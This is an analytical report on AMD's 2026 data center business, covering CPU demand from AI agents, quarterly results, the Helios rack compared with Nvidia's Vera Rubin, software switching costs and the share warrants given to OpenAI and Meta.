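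Nvidia and AMD disagree about which kind of CPU suits agents. *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Nvidia promotes the speed of Vera's individual cores. AMD emphasizes how many agents fit in a cabinet, and its Venice chips have up to 256 cores, compared with Vera's 88. But AMD estimated the number of agents from the number of threads and did not run real agents, according to its footnotes. If memory runs out first, as Zheng and colleagues found, extra threads add fewer agents than AMD's comparison implies.

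*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) offers some independent support for fast cores. It reports eight experiments in which clock speed did more than any other feature to shorten the CPU's part of a task. But some Venice models run at up to 5 gigahertz, a high speed for a server chip, so this doesn't settle the argument in Nvidia's favor. AMD has also criticized Nvidia and Arm for presenting their CPUs as designed for agents. Nvidia replied that it had relied on general principles and "product intuition" (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*).

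More agents won't necessarily mean more sales for AMD, because customers can buy from other suppliers. Meta was testing AMD's Venice CPU in its labs in July, but Qualcomm has also named Meta as a customer for its data center CPUs. If Muse needs more servers, Meta can split the order or use one supplier's offer to bargain with another.

AMD gains from agents. On the November call, Su called them "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud" and said they had contributed significantly to EPYC's growth. While CPUs are scarce, AMD can probably sell nearly every one it can get made, whatever its rivals offer. Its market share will matter more once supply catches up.

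### Could better software or GPUs reduce the need?

Agents leave most of their CPU capacity idle, so software that shares it better could reduce the number of servers needed. Park and colleagues calculated that an ideal system could cut the cost of agents' workspaces to a third. Current methods fall far short of that. When the researchers modeled shutting down each workspace after every action, the computing charge fell by 65%, but fees for saving and restoring the workspace's contents raised the total to 4.9 times the original cost.

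Other researchers have reduced the memory that agents need. *CUA-Lite* (2026) describes a desktop for agents that works without a full virtual machine and uses a sixth of the memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) presents software that moves idle agents out of memory. In its tests, agents completed all their tasks even when their combined memory needs were 8.6 times what was available. If memory limits how many agents a server can run, savings like these reduce the number of servers and CPUs needed.

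No single method suits every agent. When Choi and colleagues limited how many tools could run at once, document searches ran about three times as fast without extra cores, but coding agents ran 2.8 times slower.

Moving the work to GPUs would speed up some tools. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) compares 19 tools on CPUs and GPUs. Eleven ran more than five times faster on the GPU, and many of those were themselves AI models, for tasks such as recognizing speech or images. Programs that read documents, analyze logs or contact other services gained nothing. An agent could also do much less CPU work by requesting flight data directly from the airline's computers instead of using the browser, if the airline allows it.

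Faster GPUs may increase the need for CPUs. In tests by Raj and colleagues, tools took up to 65% of the time in coding tasks on the machine with the faster GPU, compared with up to 38% on the other machine. Choi and colleagues found that faster replies from the model also cause more tools to run at the same time. When all the coding tools shared two cores, they hit their CPU limit 78% of the time at the model's normal speed, but 41% of the time when its replies took three times as long.

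People would probably also use more agents if they were cheaper. If software cut the CPUs needed per agent by two thirds, total CPU demand would still grow as long as the number of agents more than tripled.

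## Where did AMD's data center growth come from?

AMD's data center growth came from both server CPUs and AI GPUs. GPUs probably contributed slightly more than CPUs in the second quarter of 2026, and CPUs contributed about half or more of the growth in the third. Server CPU sales rose mostly because demand and prices increased across the market, and to a lesser extent because AMD took market share from Intel. Growth rates of around 100% are also partly due to a weak 2025, when US export controls reduced AMD's GPU sales.

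### Results by quarter

AMD (2026) reported Data Center revenue of $5.4 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, just over half of the company's total. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) lists the segment's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $8.5 billion.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Data Center revenue | Data Center growth from a year earlier | Data Center's share of total |
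|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $10.3 billion | $5.4 billion | 39% | 53% |
| First, 2026 | $10.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 57% | 57% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 107% | 58% |
| Third, 2026 | $13.4 billion | $8.5 billion | 97% | 64% |
| Fourth, 2026 (AMD's outlook) | about $17 billion | not given | not given | not given |

The Data Center segment accounted for all of AMD's revenue growth in the third quarter. Its revenue rose about $4.2 billion from a year earlier, while total revenue rose $4.13 billion because the other two segments together shrank slightly.

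AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, which would be about 66% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news report *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (凤凰网, 2026). Intel forecast $15 billion to $16 billion for the same quarter. AMD would therefore outsell Intel for the first time, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *AMD earnings*, even if its revenue were at the low end of its range, about $16.5 billion.

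AMD's recent revenue forecasts have been cautious. In February, the company forecast $9.8 billion for the first quarter, plus or minus $300 million, and in May AMD (2026) reported $10.25 billion. Revenue also exceeded the top of the forecast range in the second and third quarters. It was 3–5% above the midpoint each time, and a similar margin in the fourth quarter would mean revenue of $17.5 billion to $17.8 billion.

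On the November call, Su said Data Center revenue in 2026 would be more than double the 2025 figure of $16.6 billion. The segment brought in about $21 billion in the first three quarters, so it would have to bring in more than $12 billion in the fourth. AMD did not give a separate dollar forecast for the segment.

### The weak comparison with 2025

The second quarter of 2026 was strong, but its 107% growth is measured against an unusually poor quarter a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2025, the US government restricted exports of the MI308, an Instinct GPU that AMD sold to China. AMD could not sell its stock of the chips as planned, and it took a charge of about $800 million for inventory and related costs.

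That charge reduced only AMD's profit, but the lost sales also reduced its revenue. Data Center revenue, calculated from the growth rates, fell from about $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to about $3.2 billion in the second. If it had stayed at $3.7 billion, year-over-year growth in the second quarter of 2026 would have been about 81%.

The effect on profit was larger. AMD reported that its non-GAAP operating income rose 245% in the second quarter of 2026. This adjusted measure leaves out items such as share-based pay and acquisition costs, but it includes the $800 million MI308 charge in the 2025 figure. Adding that charge back reduces the growth to about 82%.

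AMD also sold about $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the fourth quarter of 2025. Without those sales, Data Center growth in that quarter would have been about 29% instead of 39%.

Comparing each quarter with the one before avoids the problem of the weak base. Data Center revenue rose 7% in the first quarter of 2026, 16% in the second and 27% in the third. Growth therefore sped up in the third quarter, although the year-over-year rate fell from 107% in the second quarter to 97% in the third. Fourth-quarter revenue of $12 billion would be about 40% higher than the third quarter's.

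### CPUs and GPUs

AMD publishes one revenue figure for the whole Data Center segment, so outsiders must estimate how much comes from each kind of chip. *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026) gives a split for the second quarter from Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' estimates.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Increase in dollars | Average price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
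| Server CPUs | $3.9 billion | 73% | about $1.6 billion | $1,547 |
| Data center GPUs | $2.8 billion | 209% | about $1.9 billion | $18,561 |

These figures are approximate. Multiplying the GPU price by the 159,000 units that Sharma lists gives $2.95 billion, not $2.8 billion. They still show that CPUs brought in more revenue, even though one GPU brought in as much as 12 CPUs. GPU sales grew faster, partly because the export controls had reduced them a year earlier.

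In August, SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue* (2026) treated the second-quarter results as a sign of AMD's growing importance as a second supplier of AI chips, after Nvidia. That interpretation was reasonable for the second quarter, when GPUs contributed a little over half of the increase, but it fits the third quarter less well.

Su said on the November call that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled, Kovar reported. The data center segment grew 97%, so the rest of it, mostly GPUs, must have grown by less than 97%. AMD expected its AI revenue to overtake its server CPU revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney.

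These two statements put a lower limit on the CPUs' contribution. If CPUs were still the larger business in the third quarter, they brought in at least half of the $8.5 billion, or about $4.3 billion. Since their revenue more than doubled, it must have grown by over $2.1 billion, more than half of the segment's $4.2 billion increase. The limit is slightly lower if networking products, which also belong to the segment, count as neither CPUs nor AI.

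Shipment figures lead to a similar estimate. *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026) reports that companies shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor sales, put AMD's share at 35.5%. That share is about 2.9 million chips, which would have brought in about $4.5 billion at the second quarter's average price, leaving about $4.1 billion for GPUs and everything else. The shipment and share figures may not cover exactly the same chips, and higher prices in the third quarter would raise the CPU revenue estimate.

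Much of the expected growth in GPU sales was still to come. AMD began shipping its newest model, the MI455X, in volume only in the third quarter, and customers had just switched on their first Helios cabinets. To pass server revenue in a $12 billion quarter, AI revenue would have to reach about $6 billion, roughly 50% more than the third-quarter estimate. Investors who bought AMD stock in September for its GPUs were paying mainly for future sales, while CPUs already produced most of the segment's revenue.

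### Market growth, prices and gains from Intel

AMD's server revenue can rise because customers buy more or larger CPUs from every supplier, because prices go up, or because AMD takes business from competitors. Intel's results help to separate these causes. The revenue of Intel's Data Center Group rose 59% in the second quarter, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*. AMD's server revenue rose 73% on Sharma's figures, so AMD grew faster, but most of its growth was of a kind that Intel had too:

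1.73 ≈ 1.59 × 1.09

The first factor on the right is what AMD's growth would have been had it only kept pace with Intel. The second is the extra 9% it gained by growing faster. Part of the 59% came from higher prices. Huxiu reported that both companies had raised prices by 10–15% since February. Dividing 1.59 by 1.15 and by 1.10 leaves growth of about 38–45% from other sources.

| Cause | Effect on AMD's server revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
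|---|---|
| Higher prices for the same chips | 10–15% |
| Customers buying more chips, or larger and more expensive ones | 38–45% |
| AMD growing faster than Intel | 9% |

These effects multiply, so they do not add up to exactly 73%. The estimate of the price effect may be too high, since some customers had probably agreed on prices before February. Intel's group also sells products other than server CPUs. An error of several points could make AMD's gain on Intel larger than the price effect, but purchases of more or larger chips would still be the biggest cause. AMD benefited mainly from a boom in server CPUs that also helped Intel.

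AMD did gain server market share from Intel. Mercury put AMD's share at 35.5% in the third quarter, its highest so far, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. That figure covers only x86 processors, and AMD's share of all server CPUs, including Arm-based ones, is lower.

AMD's overall market share is a poor guide to its data center business because it combines servers with PCs. *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD had 34.1% of all x86 processors in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Intel won back some of the overall market with strong desktop sales, but AMD's server share rose.

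Some of AMD's new server customers may have chosen it because the waits for Intel's chips were longer. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Intel's shares fell more than 30% on October 30 after a weak forecast, and that investors were worried about its ability to meet demand. Customers who came to AMD because of a shortage could return to Intel when the shortage ends. But AMD also added dozens of first-time business customers in the third quarter, and a company that has tested its software on EPYC servers has less reason to switch back.

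### Limits on supply

AMD could not make as many processors as its customers wanted in 2026. It depends on outside companies for wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the chips, and for substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the computer. It also needs advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. Its GPUs need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. A shortage of any one of these delays finished products.

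Accounts of the November call differ on how serious AMD's supply problem was. Wheatley reported that AMD, unlike Intel, had secured the components it needed to support its growth. Eastmoney reported that management acknowledged demand was greater than supply. Both can be true if AMD had enough components to meet its own forecast but not to fill every order. Su visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October and said afterward that AMD would increase its supply substantially in the coming year.

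AMD also increased its inventories from $8.0 billion at the end of March to $11.5 billion at the end of September, mostly to prepare for data center sales. Larger inventories help AMD deliver on time, but they tie up cash and would lose value if customers canceled orders or the government restricted exports again, as it did in 2025, when AMD took a charge on its MI308 chips.

Scarce memory also raises costs. AMD expected its non-GAAP gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 56% in the third quarter to about 55% in the fourth. In August, Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research told SiliconANGLE that Helios' heavy use of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was reducing margins. A one-point fall matters little while sales are growing so fast. A 55% margin on revenue of $17 billion would leave about $9.4 billion in gross profit, compared with $7.5 billion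 in the third quarter.

### Gaming and PCs

Gaming was the weakest part of AMD's business. Its revenue fell 31% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, to $773 million, mainly because of lower sales of AMD's custom chips for game consoles. Su said this was normal for this stage of the console cycle, since sales usually fall as a console gets older.

Revenue from AMD's PC processors rose 7% to $2.9 billion in the third quarter, but industry-wide shipments of PC processors fell 6.5% from a year earlier, according to Peddie. Su said retail sales had slowed late in the quarter because memory and other components had become more expensive. AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, although it expected to do better than the market.

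The AI boom probably contributes to that decline. Memory makers supply both AI data centers and PCs, so when data centers buy more, less memory is left for PCs and prices rise. Some of the demand that increases AMD's server sales therefore hurts its PC business.

If AMD's PC revenue fell 15% from its third-quarter level, the company would lose about $440 million a quarter, roughly a tenth of what Data Center added over the past year. The Client and Gaming segment's operating profit had already fallen 34%, to $573 million, while Data Center earned $2.9 billion. But a weaker PC business makes AMD more dependent on AI spending, because it would have less profit from elsewhere if that spending slowed.

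### How the shares reacted

AMD reported better results than analysts expected in both August and November, but the shares fell after the first report and rose after the second.

| | August 4 | November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.66 (analysts expected $1.62) | $2.09 (expected $1.95) |
| Revenue | $11.54 billion (expected $11.28 billion) | $13.38 billion (expected $13.09 billion) |
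| Revenue outlook for the next quarter | $13.0 billion (expected $12.52 billion) | $17.0 billion (expected $16.2 billion) |
| Shares after the market closed | Fell, erasing that day's gain of more than 7% | Rose 5–8% |

The most likely reason for the fall in August was AMD's capital spending, which is spending on buildings and equipment. AMD spent $808 million in the quarter, more than twice the $309 million that analysts had expected, according to Sharma. In response, analysts cut their estimates of third-quarter free cash flow by 47%. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capital spending. Andrew Rocco of Zacks Investment Research told SiliconANGLE that investors had been "punishing select companies" for undisciplined spending, but he did not consider AMD's increase a serious concern. Some analysts had also hoped for third-quarter revenue above $14 billion, so the outlook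 may have disappointed their clients.

AMD published no further quarterly results before September 21, so the investors who pushed its value past $1 trillion that day had the same sales and profit figures as those who had sold in August. Investors had changed their minds about what AMD's future sales were worth or how much risk they wanted to take.

In November, AMD's shares rose more than 5% in late trading according to Wheatley, and about 8% according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. Free cash flow was weak again, down almost two thirds, but analysts had already lowered their estimates after August. AMD also beat the earnings forecast by about 7%, compared with 2.5% in August, and raised its expectations for 2027. Investors had been selling AI chip shares for a week before the report, which left more room for good news to lift the price.

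## How does AMD's Helios system compare with Nvidia's?

Helios is the first AMD system to match the specifications of Nvidia's best rack. It has 50% more high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, and its arithmetic, memory and links between GPUs are about 15–20% faster. But the performance tests that put Helios ahead are AMD's own, and Nvidia's software is better established. Some of the largest buyers also design their own AI chips, which compete with both companies' products.

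### Why AI computing moved from chips to racks

The largest AI models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so operators split each model across many GPUs. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. When several GPUs share a layer, they have to exchange and combine their partial results before the next layer can start. If a model has 60 layers with two exchanges in each, and a user wants 100 tokens a second, the GPUs have to make 12,000 exchanges a second. That leaves about 83 microseconds for each exchange and the calculation before it. If the links between the GPUs are slow, they spend much of that time waiting for data.

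Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic, but the experts used for a token may be on different GPUs, so more data has to travel between them.

AMD's previous Instinct GPUs had fast links only within a server of eight, while Nvidia already linked 72 GPUs in one rack. On mixture-of-experts models, Nvidia's GB200 rack outperformed AMD's MI355X by up to 28 times, according to Zuhair, who used data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The two chips have similar peak speeds, so most of that gap must have come from the links and the software. As late as February 2026, only Nvidia, Amazon and Google had rack-scale systems in use, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026).

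### Inside a Helios rack

A Helios rack has 18 trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one Venice CPU. Each GPU has 432 GB of high-bandwidth memory in 12 stacks. The CPUs have up to 36 TB of ordinary memory in total. Liquid cools the chips directly.

All 72 GPUs in a Helios system share one memory system, so a GPU can read data from another GPU's memory without going through a CPU. AMD connects the GPUs with UALink, an open standard for linking AI chips, and sends the UALink messages through Ethernet switches (AMD, 2026). Ethernet is the most common kind of data center network, but it wasn't designed to carry UALink messages. In *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, Shilov (2026) warned that using Ethernet this way could reduce performance.

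Separate network cards connect each Helios rack to other racks. These links carry 43 TB a second, compared with 260 TB a second inside the rack, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. Operators therefore try to keep each copy of a model within one rack.

Nvidia uses its own NVLink technology for the links inside its racks, while AMD uses open standards, which let other companies supply parts of the system. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), for example, plans to use a Juniper switch designed with Broadcom, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) considers this openness a more lasting advantage than any benchmark result. That is plausible, since both companies plan to replace their racks with faster ones. AMD's next GPU series, the MI500, is due in 2027.

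### The two racks on paper

The figures below are the makers' own specifications, not measurements. The power figure is a calculation from Nvidia's data.

| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 18 Venice, up to 256 cores each | 36 Vera, 88 cores each |
| High-bandwidth memory | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,700 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
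| Peak compute, 4-bit numbers, dense | 2,900 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| Peak compute, 8-bit numbers, dense | 1,400 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Links between GPUs in the rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Network out of the rack | 43 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |
| Power | not given | about 180 kilowatts |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Chips calculate faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, but less precisely.

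TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* reported that AMD led on compute per GPU while Nvidia led on compute per rack. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so the same company must lead on both measures. The discrepancy comes from mixing sparse and dense figures. Nvidia's figure of 3,600 petaflops for inference is sparse, meaning it assumes that the chip can skip some calculations because certain numbers in the model are zero. On the dense figures, which count every calculation, AMD leads by 15% both per GPU and per rack.

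AMD's bandwidth lead has grown since the July launch because Nvidia's specifications have fallen. Wccftech published an earlier Nvidia table that listed 1,580 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 260 TB/s between GPUs. Helios had 6% more memory bandwidth than that and no lead in bandwidth between GPUs, but it now leads by about 20% in both. SemiAnalysis had predicted part of the change, reporting that memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted.

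Power is harder to compare because AMD's launch announcements list no power figure for Helios. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data center it designed can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, which presumably includes a share of the power for other equipment. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the power of each Rubin GPU by 500 watts to 2,300, so the 72 GPUs alone could draw about 166 kilowatts. Su said in August that Helios produced up to 15% more than its competitor at the same rack power, according to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year*.

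AMD has a much larger lead in scientific computing, which often needs 64-bit numbers. The MI430X, a related GPU for supercomputers, reaches 288 teraflops at that precision, almost nine times Rubin's 33. The difference matters for weather or physics simulations but very little for AI models. AMD doesn't expect the chip to be available until 2027.

### Tests of performance

Peak figures are a poor guide to real speed. AMD acknowledged that its GPUs would run well below their peak in practice, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The gap depends on the model, the software and how quickly each user needs a reply.

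The best-known public tests are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry group MLCommons. Companies test their own machines under common rules, and competitors can review the results. SemiAnalysis runs its own tests, called InferenceX.

| Result | Who produced it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin | AMD, July | Estimate based on modeled speeds and projected rental prices |
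| MI455X produces up to 30% more tokens per second than Rubin on DeepSeek-R1 | AMD, October | AMD's own test, compared with Nvidia's MLPerf entry |
| Vera Rubin has up to 3.7 times the throughput of Nvidia's previous rack | Nvidia, September | MLPerf entry |
| Vera Rubin does over 10 times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation | Nvidia, November | MLPerf entry |

AMD's claim about tokens per dollar is the weakest of these because AMD had to predict both the speed and the price of each system. Nvidia could also cut its prices. If Helios produced 30% more tokens for the same money, a cut of about 23% would make Nvidia's tokens per dollar equal.

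The October test is better evidence, since AMD measured a real chip. It recorded 21,333 tokens a second per GPU, compared with an implied 16,400 or so for Nvidia's. But Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, pointed out that AMD ran the test itself and did not submit it to MLPerf. The test also measured total output with all the requests supplied in advance. Chatbots and agents need to reply quickly to requests that arrive at any time, and a machine that leads on total output may not lead on reply speed.

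Better software could also erase a lead of this size. Nvidia's entry dated from September, a month before AMD's test. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software improvements alone made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times faster since the previous round. AMD can improve its software too, so both companies' results are likely to be out of date soon.

In the September MLPerf round, AMD entered its older MI355X. A cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs had the highest total output on DeepSeek-R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's largest entries had 288 GPUs, so AMD's win partly reflects the size of its cluster. The result also shows that AMD's software could coordinate hundreds of GPUs. On another model, GPT-OSS 120B, Nvidia led among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs.

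Nvidia's November results include Endpoints, a new MLPerf test that imitates agents, whose prompts grow longer with every step. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia was also the only company with results on every test in that month's training round. A customer with many kinds of work might value that breadth more than a 30% lead on one model.

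Independent tests of the two racks would be more useful than any of these results. Both companies have promised to take part in InferenceX with their newest systems, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

### Why more memory can lower the cost of inference

Comparing two of AMD's GPUs can isolate the effect of memory size. In November, AMD announced a second GPU for Helios, the MI450X. It has the same computing power and memory bandwidth as the MI455X, but 288 GB of memory instead of 432 GB. Nvidia's Rubin also has 288 GB.

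Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters and stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte. One copy takes 1,000 GB. The GPUs also store calculations for each conversation's text in a KV cache, so that they don't have to repeat them for every new token. In this example, the cache takes 4 GB per conversation. To write one more token in every conversation, the GPUs read the whole model once and each conversation's cache once. Each token therefore costs less when more conversations share a reading of the model.

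Four MI450X GPUs have 1,152 GB of memory. Loading a 1,000 GB model leaves 152 GB, enough for 38 conversations. Four MI455X GPUs have 1,728 GB, which leaves 728 GB, enough for 182 conversations. Either group can read 93.2 TB a second. The MI450X group reads all its memory in 12.4 milliseconds and generates one token per conversation in that time, or about 3,070 tokens a second. The MI455X group takes 18.5 milliseconds, but it handles more conversations at once and so generates about 9,820 tokens a second. If both groups cost the same to run, a token from the MI455X group would cost less than a third as much.

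Users would notice slower responses, with each conversation receiving about 54 tokens a second instead of 81, because the GPUs have to read more data before generating each token.

The advantage also depends on how many GPUs share the model:

tokens per second per GPU = (B ÷ C) × (1 − W ÷ (N × M))

B is each GPU's memory bandwidth, M is each GPU's memory, N is the number of GPUs, W is the size of the model, and C is the memory per conversation.

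| GPUs sharing one copy | Tokens per second per GPU, 288 GB | Tokens per second per GPU, 432 GB | Advantage of more memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 770 | 2,450 | 3.2 times |
| 8 | 3,300 | 4,140 | 26% |
| 72 | 5,540 | 5,640 | 2% |

Extra memory helps most when the model nearly fills the GPUs. If all 72 GPUs in a rack share one copy of the model, it takes up little of their total memory and the advantage almost disappears. With a model ten times as large, the advantage would be 31% even across the full rack. The calculation assumes that memory speed is the only limit. In practice, spreading a model over more GPUs also increases the traffic between them, which favors GPUs with enough memory to fit the model in a smaller group.

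Su similarly said in August that the benefit of Helios' memory depended on the workload. AMD's decision to sell the MI450X suggests that some customers don't need 432 GB. The smaller version uses eight memory stacks instead of 12, which helps while high-bandwidth memory is scarce. AMD hasn't published a price for it, so customers' savings are unknown.

### CUDA, ROCm and the cost of switching

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. It includes a programming language based on C++, tools for finding errors, and large libraries of code for common calculations. Nvidia released it in 2007, and researchers and companies have built on it since. Programs written in CUDA run only on Nvidia's GPUs. ROCm is AMD's equivalent, and much of it is open source.

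Most AI developers rarely write CUDA directly. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which supports both companies' chips, so a simple model may run on AMD's GPUs with few changes. Making it run fast is harder. The companies that operate the largest models write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the GPU, and tune them for a particular chip's memory and links. To switch suppliers, they have to rewrite many of these kernels, check that the model still gives the right answers, and find faults that appear only when thousands of GPUs work together. A team that spends six months on this also delays its other work.

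AMD's software has often been the weaker part of its systems. Chen, Patel and colleagues spent six months checking the claim that AMD's servers were cheaper to run for inference. Their report, *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (2025), found that the answer varied by task and criticized gaps in AMD's software testing. After another round of SemiAnalysis tests in February 2026, a summary on the forum SemiWiki described AMD's hardware as promising but said that AMD still had to make its software improvements work well together.

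AI coding agents could make switching much easier because they can rewrite and test kernels. AMD built its new development platform, ROCm.ai, for agents such as Claude and Codex. Su said on the November call that its tools could cut weeks of performance work to hours.

AMD's main example is from Anthropic. According to Su, one engineer there used Claude to get Anthropic's newest model running on AMD GPUs in a weekend, with strong performance. The engineer used racks of the older MI355X, not Helios. Other customers may take longer, because Anthropic knows its own model thoroughly, makes the agent that did the work and has a large agreement with AMD. Once a model runs, an operator still has to show that it stays fast and reliable for millions of users.

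Even so, a customer that can test AMD's chips in days can more convincingly threaten to leave Nvidia. But agents that can move a model from CUDA to ROCm can probably also move it to Google's or Amazon's chips, or back to Nvidia's. Easier switching would therefore help AMD gain customers but make them harder to keep.

### From launch to the first racks

Early in 2026, observers disagreed about when Helios would arrive. SemiAnalysis reported that the MI455X might be late, and AMD quickly replied that Helios was on target for the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. The Next Web gave a later schedule, with engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027.

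| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| July 23 | AMD launches Helios and says that it is in production |
| Third quarter | AMD begins volume shipments of the MI455X |
| By November 3 | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their first racks running |
| Early November | Supermicro begins shipping Helios systems |
| December 2 | HPE is preparing to ship its version before the end of the year |

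AMD met its target for first shipments. It has not disclosed how many racks it has shipped, so outsiders can't tell how far it is from mass production. Su expected a substantial increase in the fourth quarter, and AMD's revenue forecast for that quarter depends partly on it. Deployment of Anthropic's first gigawatt begins only in the first half of 2027.

Su said the first racks were performing very well and mentioned no faults. Customers' results would be better evidence. Problems with a new rack, such as leaks, failed cables or software errors that can stop many GPUs at once, may appear only after months of heavy use.

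Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production, and it had a system ready for September's MLPerf tests. When investors pushed AMD's value past $1 trillion that month, they had AMD's specifications and promises for Helios, but not its October test or confirmation that customers were running the racks.

### Chips that customers design themselves

Besides Nvidia, AMD competes with customers that design their own AI chips. Google has developed seven generations of its TPU, Amazon has Trainium, and OpenAI is preparing its first chip. These customers usually get help from a company such as Broadcom, which turns their plans into a chip that a manufacturer like TSMC can produce.

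A company that designs its own chip can leave out features its models don't use, and it avoids paying a GPU maker's full profit margin. But it has to spend heavily before it receives any chips, and it needs its own software. Suppose the design and software cost $1 billion and each chip saves $10,000 compared with buying a GPU. The company would need 100,000 chips to recover its money. At Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, a gigawatt of equipment is about 400,000 GPUs, so the largest AI developers could recover the cost easily, but most other companies could not.

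Designing a custom chip is also risky because it takes years, and a chip made for today's models may suit later ones badly. GPUs are more flexible, and customers can order an existing design. On the November call, AMD's management described the choice as a trade-off between cost, flexibility and how soon the equipment can be in use, according to Eastmoney.

Google's chips show that customers' own designs can compete at the highest level. In November's MLPerf training tests, Google kept pace with Nvidia, which used up to 10,240 GPUs (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Training v6.1*). Inference is harder to judge because Google did not enter its newest TPU in the spring round (Kim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*).

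Nvidia remains the easiest choice for a company that wants to run many kinds of models immediately with software its engineers already know. AMD is most attractive to a buyer whose models need a lot of memory, who can't get enough of Nvidia's chips, or who wants a second supplier to bargain with. Designing its own chip makes the most sense for a company with very large amounts of predictable work, such as running one popular chatbot.

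The largest buyers can use both. OpenAI uses Nvidia's systems, has its first Helios racks running and is developing its own chip. Its custom systems will compete with AMD's GPUs for the same work, but they use AMD's EPYC host CPUs. If OpenAI moved work to them, AMD would still earn some revenue, though much less than from a Helios rack with its 72 GPUs.

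## How do AMD's share warrants for OpenAI and Meta work?

AMD has given OpenAI and Meta a warrant each, which lets the holder buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent a share. They earn the right to buy these shares in portions, as they buy more GPUs and as AMD's share price rises. Neither had earned any shares by September 26, 2026. The warrants are in effect a discount given in shares, which grows with AMD's share price. At the price AMD reached on September 21, Meta's warrant could be worth as much as all the GPUs Meta has to buy to earn it.

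### The terms

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. AMD issued one to OpenAI and one to Meta, each together with an agreement to sell GPUs. US companies file a Form 8-K after major events. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the main terms for OpenAI, and its *Form 8-K* (2026) gives those for Meta.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Date of issue | October 5, 2025 | February 23, 2026 |
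| Shares | up to 160 million | up to 160 million |
| Price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Binding order | first gigawatt | first gigawatt |
| First portion vests | after AMD delivers the first gigawatt | when AMD ships the first gigawatt |
| Purchases needed for all the shares | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
| Share price target for the last portion | $600 | $600 |
| Expiry | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |

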